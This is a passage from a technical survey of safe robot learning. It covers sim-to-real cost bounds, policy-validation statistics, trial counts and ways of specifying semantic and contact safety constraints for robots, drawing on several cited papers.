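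γᵏ⁺¹ E[ V(real next state) − V(simulated next state) ].

Suppose that V never changes by more than L per unit of distance between states. The difference is then at most γᵏ⁺¹ L E[D], where D is the distance between the real and simulated next states. If transitions are random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift the simulated outcomes to match the real ones. The factors γᵏ⁺¹ add up to γ/(1 − γ) over all steps, which gives the bound of As and colleagues:

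C_real(π) ≤ E[ C_ξ(π) ] + γL/(1 − γ) × E[D].

The last average is over the states that the policy visits in the simulators, with more weight on early steps.

If the real cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the simulated 2 m/s², its speed after 0.02 seconds differs from the prediction by 0.01 m/s. For γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average distance of 0.01, the added term is 0.99 × 1/0.01 × 0.01 = 0.99. With a budget of 1, the simulated cost would have to be at most 0.01.

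L can be much larger than 1 when a small difference in position determines whether the cart ends up past the line. In the example with the two approaches, the future cost is 100 at one place and 0 a metre away, so L is 100. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, which has a weight of 0.01, and they place 2% of the outcomes a metre off, so the average distance is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The added term is then 99 × 100 × 0.0002 = 1.98. This equals the difference between the real and simulated costs, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

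### Disagreement in place of the unknown distance

Engineers do not know D or L before they run the robot. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, therefore estimates the added term from how much the simulators disagree:

1. At each simulated step, give the same state and command to n simulators with different parameters.
2. Calculate the variance of each state variable in their predictions, and add these variances to obtain the disagreement v.
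3. Replace the cost c of the step with c + λv, where λ is a weight that the engineer chooses.
4. Train the policy with any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), so that the average penalized cost stays within the budget.

Suppose that three simulators of the cart give it maximum braking decelerations of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 m/s². After a fiftieth of a second of full braking, their predicted speeds are spaced 0.01 m/s apart, so v is about 0.00007. While the cart coasts, the predictions are identical and v is zero. With λ = 15,000, each step of full braking adds about 1 to the cost. Because v is proportional to the square of the braking command, the policy learns to brake early and gently, which also leaves some braking in reserve.

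The policy is safe on the real robot if the penalty is at least as large as the true added term at every state and command. To show that λv can be large enough, As and colleagues make three further assumptions:

- The real dynamics and each simulator are close to the average of the simulators, within a limit ε on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- The possible states lie in a bounded region.
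- At every state and command, the simulators' predictions differ from their average by at least some minimum distance.

Under these assumptions, D is at most the sum of a multiple of v, a multiple of ε and two terms that shrink as n grows. Adding simulators does not reduce the ε term. Our coasting cart example violates the third assumption because all the simulators make the same prediction.

Like the networks in an ensemble, the simulators can all share an error, such as a missing slippery strip in front of the wall. The first assumption excludes large errors of this kind, but nobody can check it with simulated data alone. In six tests that used a second simulator in place of reality, the penalty was larger than the amount by which training had understated the cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

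### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two physical robots.

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal past three obstacles | Follow changing speed and turning commands |
| Cost per step | Kinetic energy in a collision, plus 1 outside the arena | 1 if any joint is in the outer quarter of its range |
| Real trials | 5 per policy | 10 per policy |
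| Domain randomization | Within budget in simulation, far over it on the robot | Within budget in simulation, far over it on the robot |
| SPiDR | Within budget on the robot | Within budget on the robot |

The SPiDR paper plots the measured costs instead of listing them, but the difference between SPiDR and ordinary domain randomization is large. SPiDR's caution didn't noticeably reduce the reward on the Go1, and it increased the reward on the race car, because the policy trained with domain randomization often overshot the goal. When PPO replaced the learning algorithm on the Go1, SPiDR again met the constraint and domain randomization did not.

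The other baselines are less informative. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed commands in 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, but it had trained without domain randomization. On the race car, training with a smaller budget reduced the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the constraint. When the training budget was set to zero, the algorithm failed to find a policy that met it in simulation.

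As and colleagues used the robots to choose λ, although they call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no real data. They started with a high value and lowered it until the measured cost was close to the budget. The first deployment can be safe without real data if the initial λ is high enough, but an engineer can't determine how high that is without knowing the simulator's errors. The constraint is also only at Safety Level I.

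Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, object that a policy that must be safe in many possible environments is often too cautious in the real one. Their policy receives an estimate of its current environment, based on recent transitions. It starts out risk-averse and takes more risk as the estimate becomes more accurate. For example, a cart would first drive as if its brakes were weak, then speed up after a few good stops. This recovers some performance, but the cart has to learn while driving on the real floor, where it could crash.

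### Testing a candidate with the incumbent's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training procedure and does not certify a particular policy on a particular robot. Their method, Dejavu, starts with an incumbent, a policy that already runs on the robot and keeps its expected cost within the limit. After a candidate policy is trained in simulation, Dejavu estimates its cost on the robot using data from the incumbent's real runs. The candidate may control the robot only if it passes this test.

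The estimate relies on importance weighting. Suppose late braking has an average cost of 2 and early braking has none. The incumbent brakes late in 20% of runs and early in the rest, while the candidate would brake late in 30%. Each of the incumbent's late runs therefore counts 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times. The weighted average cost is 0.2 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.6, which equals the candidate's true expected cost, 0.3 × 2. The calculation uses no model of the brakes and no runs of the candidate on the cart.

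A full run contains many commands, so the weights multiply. The weight at step k is

ρₖ = Π π̃(uᵢ | xᵢ) / π(uᵢ | xᵢ), for i from 0 to k,

where π̃ and π are the probabilities with which the candidate and the incumbent choose the command that the robot executed. The incumbent has to choose its commands partly at random, because its data contains no information about commands it never sends. Even small differences between the policies can produce extreme weights. If the candidate is 10% more likely to choose each of 50 commands, the weight reaches 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

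Dejavu handles this by using a penalty during training to keep the candidate similar to the incumbent, and by capping each ρₖ at a fixed value (about 2.7 in the experiments) when calculating the cost. If the cap takes effect, Dejavu underestimates the cost, which is the dangerous kind of error, so the proof assumes that the cap never takes effect.

### A bound that holds whenever testing stops

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if the sample size is chosen beforehand. If an engineer recalculates it after every run and stops as soon as the result is good, an unsafe candidate gets many chances to pass. Tangri and Calliess use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability.

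We can understand it as a bet. Divide each run's weighted cost by the largest possible value, so that the result Y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler who believes that the candidate is safe starts with a capital of 1, which changes after every run by the factor

1 + b(m − Y).

The gambler chooses the stake b before seeing Y. If the candidate's true average cost is above m, every bet is unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Reaching 1/α at any point is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe.

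For example, with m = 0.2, b = 0.5 and α = 5%, a run without any cost multiplies the capital by 1.1. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 20, which takes 32 runs if none of them has a cost. A run with the highest possible cost multiplies the capital by 0.6, and it takes more than five runs without cost to make up the loss.

### One error budget for endless updates

A robot may receive many new policies over its life. If each test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe one, the guarantee would be worthless after 20 tests. Dejavu divides a fixed total α among successive incumbents in the shares

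1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …,

which add up to 1 however many there are. With α = 7.5%, the first incumbent's share is 3.75%. Half of this is for the first candidate, and the other half is a reserve for later candidates in case the first one fails.

When a candidate succeeds, its share of α carries over to the next test, because a correct approval uses none of the allowed error. In a long series of successes, the level of each test therefore approaches 0.65α, or about 4.8%, instead of falling to zero. Data collection starts again after a success, when a new incumbent takes control of the robot, but after a failure the next candidate can use the data already collected.

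Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost is above the limit is at most α plus the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. In their experiments the total was 10%. The proof holds for any simulator, however inaccurate, under these assumptions:

- The initial policy is safe, or its own real runs have shown this with high confidence.
- The cost per step has a known upper limit.
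- The cap on the weights never takes effect.
- Nobody trains or selects a candidate using the current incumbent's real data.
- The incumbent's runs are independent, and the robot's dynamics and starting conditions do not change.

Worn brakes would violate the last assumption. The first assumption can also be difficult to verify, because an engineer without a proof has to run the initial policy on the robot before knowing whether it is safe.

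### What the test costs, and where it has run

A poor simulator makes Dejavu slower but not less safe, because candidates close to the cost limit need more data. High caps also increase the amount of data needed. In a task with a discounted cost limit of 5, the cap of 2.7 allows weighted costs of up to 272. Even a candidate with no cost would need about 425 incumbent runs to pass the first test. A candidate with half the permitted cost would need at least 850 runs on average, which would take nearly five hours at 20 seconds per run.

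Tangri and Calliess ran Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks. Every test used a second simulator with different parameters in place of the real robot.

| Task | Cost limit | Average "real" steps used | Average capped weight (1 if the cap never takes effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner with a speed limit | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| Navigation around hazards | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
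| Crossing a grid with icy tiles | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

At 50 commands per second, 9.57 million steps would take a physical robot 53 hours.

The cap took effect in every task, as the last column shows, so the proof did not strictly cover the experiments. If the capped weight averaged 0.80 at every step, the runner's true cost could be up to 20 higher than the estimate, four times the limit. The possible error is smaller if most of the loss occurs late in a run, when discounting reduces its importance. Dejavu stayed within its error budget in separate test runs of the deployed policies.

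Dejavu also earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older test for new policies was just as safe, but hardly any improved policies passed it. SPiDR was safe in all three tasks but needed a penalty weight tuned to each "real" environment. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

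### Bounding the gap state by state

A simulation-gap function takes a third route by bounding the difference between two models at every state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple set of equations f with a detailed, random simulator f̂. For each state variable i, they look for a function Γᵢ such that

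| E[ f̂ᵢ(x, u, w) ] − fᵢ(x, u) | ≤ Γᵢ(x, u),

where w is the simulator's randomness. They run the simulator many times from each point on a dense grid of states, fit Γᵢ to the differences and add allowances for sampling error and for the states between grid points. A controller can then treat the gap as a bounded disturbance, like the slopes in the cart's floor.

An earlier version that ignored the simulator's randomness led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, while the new version led to none. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) likewise uses the gap to design a controller for a detailed simulator.

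The guarantee applies with about 96% confidence and covers only the average path, so individual runs could still collide. The bound is also very loose, allowing a position error of about 0.11 in a hundredth of a second, during which the robot moves at most 0.01. A controller can hardly correct errors eleven times larger than its own movements, so the 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

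Despite the paper's title, both models are computer models, so the guarantee extends to the robot only if the detailed simulator closely matches it. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to use real data to measure the gap between the simulator and the robot. This seems possible for a small robot, but the TurtleBot study needed 1,000 simulated transitions for every combination of grid point and command, far more than a physical robot could supply.

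### How many real trials are enough

Testing the finished policy on the robot avoids the question of the gap. If each trial has an independent probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The remaining upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the probability of a violation |
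|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single violation raises the number of trials needed to support a 1% limit on the violation rate from about 300 to about 475. The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the robot will be used.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, an unusually large number, in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulator. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, but the safety rate barely changed (99.1% and 99.2%). If the safety rate is the share of safe trials, four trials were unsafe, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of an unsafe trial is about 1.8%. This is good evidence that a cautious policy can remain safe when its performance drops, at least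 in a room that the simulator reproduces.

Much lower failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing. Showing that a robot fails less than once per million hours, the rate that performance level d requires of a protective stop, would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Running day and night, one robot would need 342 years and a fleet of 1,000 about four months. Strictly speaking, any change to the policy during that time would restart the count.

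### When simulated trials can count as evidence

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. For each real trial, they recreate the same objects and starting positions in the simulator. The average difference within these pairs corrects the simulator's bias:

estimate = average over all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

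Suppose 2% of 1,000 simulated cart runs contain a violation. In 50 pairs of real and simulated runs, the real cart has three violations and the simulated cart has one. The difference is 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid no matter how poor the simulator is. If real and simulated outcomes usually match within each pair, the interval is narrower than one from the real trials alone.

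Using simulation, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to evaluate two learned manipulation policies. In another case, the simulator was too inaccurate to help. They measured how well the policies did their tasks, not how often the policies caused harm.

The saving would probably be smaller for rare violations. If real and simulated outcomes match in all n pairs, the same calculation as before shows that up to 3/n of real trials could still be unsafe even though their simulated counterparts are safe. Reducing this figure to 1% takes 300 pairs, but 300 real trials without a violation would support a 1% limit without any simulator.

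Simulation is more useful when engineers test the parts of the simulator that safety depends on. In each test stop, they can record the robot's braking rate and delay as well as whether it passed, and compare these measurements with the simulator's assumptions. If they measure braking on wet and dry floors, with full and empty loads, they can simulate the policy over the whole measured range and add a margin for measurement error.

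Engineers should choose this range before they see how the policy performs, and include the states in which the robot has the least room to stop. Some real trials in those states, ideally with a soft barrier in place of the wall, would show whether the simulator omits something important. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and a case built this way would need all three. Its conclusion would apply only while the brakes stay within the measured range, so engineers would have to repeat the test stops as the tires wear.

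## Whether unsafe states can be written down

Every formal criterion described so far needs someone to supply a constraint function g. For the cart and the wall, g is simply −d. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot commands. Writing g for a robot controlled by such a model is much harder, because people can ask the robot to do almost anything in a home or workplace.

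### Hazards that depend on context

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as collisions and falls. Semantic safety depends on what objects are and how people use them. A robot violates it by serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, or by leaving a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint. They also see no sharp boundary between the two kinds, because semantic mistakes have physical consequences too, often after a delay.

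A robot arm can safely carry a cup of water over a bare table but not over a laptop. The arm's position and speed can be identical in both cases, so no function of the arm's state can distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one. An engineer can add the laptop's position to the state and forbid the space above it, but this rule would needlessly restrict the arm when it carries a dry sponge, and it would not cover a different appliance that the next room may contain.

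Some hazards depend on easily overlooked relationships between objects. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot can pull the pitcher off the table without touching it.

### Tasks that require contact

Forbidding contact is no use when the task is to insert a plug, grind a surface or massage a person. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, define safety in such tasks partly through limits on force. If our cart has to push a plug into a socket in the wall, the constraint becomes

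g = F − F_max,

where F is the contact force and F_max its limit. Further constraints can limit how quickly the force rises, or its impulse, which is force added up over time.

A limit on position cannot replace a limit on force. Suppose a robot presses on a surface with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and its controller holds the target position rigidly. A target 1 mm too deep produces 25 N, so staying below 5 N requires an accuracy of 0.2 mm. If the controller instead yields like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m, the same error produces about 0.5 N. Learned policies for contact tasks therefore often output a target force or stiffness, and a conventional controller computes the motor torques.

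Force limits are easier to write down than most household hazards because they have a number and a unit. Zhang and colleagues give the example "do not exceed 5 N on cable". A sensor can measure the force, but the robot still has to recognize the cable. The limit is also hard to enforce because the equations of motion change abruptly when an object starts to stick or slide, and a single barrier function often fails across such changes.

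### Asking a language model for the constraints

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to propose constraints for a safety filter on a Franka arm. Their system maps the scene with cameras and queries the model about each object, for instance whether a cup of water may pass above a laptop. If the answer is no, the system extends the laptop's outline upwards and builds a barrier function that keeps the cup out of that space. The system can also use the model's answers to make the arm keep the cup upright or approach an object slowly.

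When a person steered the cup around the laptop without a filter, the arm violated a constraint 59% of the time. A filter that only prevented collisions reduced this to 42%, and the new filter had no violations in any of its 40 test runs. However, the count of semantic violations used the constraints that the language model had generated, so it left out any hazard the model had missed.

Brunke and colleagues tested the proposals separately on a set of more than 50 correct constraints. Asking one question at a time found 99% of them, and 60% of the proposals were correct; the rest would restrict the robot needlessly. Asking for all the constraints at once found only 78%, which would leave some hazards unprotected, and 29% of the proposals were correct. The 99% may be too high for new homes, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data.

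*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that lets a mobile robot infer its own rules as it moves. CORE sends camera images to a model that processes both images and text. The model might classify the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. A second network then finds the sign in the image, and a barrier function keeps the robot away. The researchers ran 60 simulated trials and steered the robot towards a hazard, such as a line of traffic cones, in half of them.

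| Source of the rules | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE, from camera images | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| A language model, before the robot starts | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

CORE behaved correctly in 26 of 30 trials on a physical Spot, a four-legged robot. In one of the four failures, the model's rule was too cautious. The other three came from errors in detecting objects or placing constraints. The barrier function enforced every correct constraint, both in simulation and on the robot.

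CORE also has to recognize a hazard before the robot reaches it. In a separate test, the model took 4.1 seconds per image, and a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 4.1 m in that time.

### Learning the constraint from examples

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learned a constraint that would be very hard to write by hand. A Franka arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any, although its cameras could not see the sweets. The researchers recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the images that showed a failure. They then trained a world model and a classifier ℓ whose output is negative for failures.

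The filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with ℓ as the safety margin and the world model in place of known dynamics. A neural network approximates the value V, which is negative once a failure is unavoidable. In a simulated task with toppling blocks, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

With the filter, a policy that tended to lift the bag from the wrong end spilled in 63.6% fewer runs. It still spilled in 26.4% of its 15 runs, but lost less than 5% of the bag's contents in all but one of those. In a simulated driving task where the correct safe set was known, the filter missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states. Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly solved filter would assure safety only with respect to its training data.

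Later methods let users change the constraint without retraining the filter. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and conformal prediction sets the share of failures the filter should recognize. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) accepts constraints in words. It does not guarantee that the robot satisfies them, and it performs worse on unfamiliar constraints.

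Other methods correct a learned filter while the robot runs. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter when the world model's predictions are wrong. This improved safety on hardware, but the method reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves an upper limit on the long-run share of steps at which the task policy's commands violate a learned safety margin. The robot can stay within this limit and still do harm if the margin is wrong.

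### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned constraint to train the policy instead of filtering its commands. The method improves a vision-language-action model inside a world model that generates video, so the robot doesn't have to collide with anything to learn. For each group of four related tasks, the researchers trained the world model and a contact predictor on 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. Training the policy then repeats these steps:

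1. From one starting image and instruction, generate 16 imagined runs. The policy proposes eight commands at a time, and the world model predicts the resulting video frames.
2. Score each frame for task success, and predict the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.
3. Average the success scores to obtain the run's reward r, and average its 16 highest contact probabilities to obtain its cost c.
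4. Compare each run with the others in its group, and make the commands of the better runs more likely.

The comparison uses

A = A_r − ηA_c,

where A_r and A_c measure how far a run's reward and cost are above the group's averages, in standard deviations. The multiplier η works like λ in other Lagrangian methods, with a budget of 0.2 for the average cost.

A run can stay within this budget and still include collisions. If the contact predictor assigns probability 1 to contact at three steps and 0 at all others, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. The researchers caution that meeting the budget in imagination does not show that the robot meets the original constraint. The multiplier also still needs tuning. On one simulated task, initial η values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%.

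For the physical tests, the researchers adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. Franka arms had to put a bowl on a plate, pick out an apple, put bread in a toaster, stack two blocks, and stack blocks with two arms. In every task, a box stood in the way. All seven methods started from the same vision-language-action model, and each had ten trials per task.

| Method | Approach | Task success | Success without touching the box |
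|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitates collision-free demonstrations | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | Adds a barrier-function filter | 18% | 16% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with reward only | 36% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | Reinforcement learning with a cost limit | 40% | 36% |
| WMPO | World model, no safety constraint | 52% | 18% |
| WoVR | World model, no safety constraint | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | World model with a cost limit | 76% | 70% |

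SafeDojo succeeded safely in 35 of 50 trials, and the next safest method in 18. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials per task are too few to compare the methods on a single task. Three of SafeDojo's 38 successful trials involved contact, but the table doesn't show how many of the 12 failed trials did, so the arm touched the box in between 6% and 30% of trials.

In simulation, SafeDojo's advantage came largely from finishing more tasks. With obstacles close to the target, it succeeded safely in 53% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 29% for AEGIS. But averaged across the 16 tasks, AEGIS avoided collisions in 82% of runs and SafeDojo in 73%. With obstacles in positions not used in training, SafeDojo and SafeVLA succeeded safely almost equally often. SafeDojo also treats all contact alike, because its labels record only whether a collision occurred, not its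 force.

### Rules about the order of events

Whether an action is safe can depend on what happened earlier. A clean bowl and a gripper look the same whether or not the gripper has just touched raw meat. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote ten rule templates for such cases in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They cover eight categories, including collisions, contamination and the release of objects. One template is

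□( grasped → (stable U released) ).

The symbol □ means "at every step" and U means "until". A rule written with these symbols can require that whenever the robot holds an object, its grasp remains stable until it releases the object. Software turns each rule into a small state machine that follows the run and detects violations.

The templates refer to properties such as "fragile" instead of individual objects, so one rule can apply to many objects. Huang and colleagues assigned 60 properties to 262 kinds of objects and fixtures, and drew on American workplace-safety and food-hygiene guidance for the hazards. This is evidence that people can write down many context-dependent hazards, at least for kitchens. *MANIGUARD* (2026) is another benchmark that tests robot manipulation against explicit specifications.

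Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on two sets of simulated tasks, with 50 runs per task. They counted violations per opportunity, so a robot that grasps 200 objects and loses its grip on six has a rate of 0.03. On the simpler set, LIBERO, more successful policies were also safer. On the more complex RoboCasa365, more successful policies tended to be less safe, but this correlation covered only five policies and was not statistically significant.

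The results within individual runs are more convincing. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, but successful runs also contained violations. For plating and serving food, the rate was about 0.10 in successful runs and 0.06 overall. On RoboCasa365, the rate rose from about 0.03 for the shortest tasks to 0.075 for the longest. The monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, which a physical robot would have to estimate with its sensors.

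### How naming errors limit a guarantee

Control theorists reply that established methods apply once someone has specified the unsafe set of states. CORE's barrier function and Nakamura and colleagues' reachability analysis support this view. These methods can also handle rules that depend on past events. A state machine tracks those events, and adding its current state to the robot's state turns such a rule into an ordinary constraint.

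Critics answer that a filter can perfectly enforce the wrong constraint. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, concludes that formal checks give strong guarantees only if their criteria, state estimates and assumptions about dynamics represent the task accurately. The formulas for all three safety levels take g as given and contain no term for errors in it.

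We can add one with the union bound. Let ε be the probability that the robot's constraints fail to cover some hazard during a run, and δ the probability that the robot violates the constraints it has. Then

Pr[ no harm during the run ] ≥ 1 − ε − δ.

A perfect filter makes δ zero but leaves ε unchanged. A robot at Level III with respect to a learned constraint therefore qualifies for only Level II with respect to the actual hazards, and only if someone has measured ε. Without that measurement, it qualifies for only Level I. The robot may be safer than its level indicates, because the policy might never carry the cup over the laptop even without a constraint against it.

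The cap is low even for accurate models. If a run involves ten hazards and the model misses each with a probability of 1%, the bound guarantees only a 90% chance of a safe run. Guaranteeing 99% requires a miss rate of 0.1% per hazard. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that rate takes about 3,000 hazards without a miss, around 60 times as many as Brunke and colleagues had in their test set.

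CORE is unusual because its guarantee accounts for naming errors. Ravichandran and colleagues allow a total risk of 10% per run and reserve a third of it for situations in which the model cannot recognize the hazard. If they estimated the detection rates correctly, each run has at least a 90% chance of being safe. In simulation, CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks. This result is consistent with the guarantee but does not confirm it, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 20%.

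One way to reduce ε is to permit only what the robot has recognized as safe. CORE does this with floors and other surfaces, so failing to recognize a safe floor merely stops the robot. This doesn't solve the problem of the lamp, because the robot may recognize every object correctly and still miss the connection between them. Tsai and colleagues propose that when the robot cannot see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask the user.

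Naming a new hazard can also invalidate an existing safe set. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds but tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. Stopping in 0.87 seconds reduced the tilt to 5 degrees. If our cart carries a full cup, it has to brake more gently and needs more room to stop. A person or a model must detect that the cup is full before a control theorist can calculate the new safe set, which takes one line.
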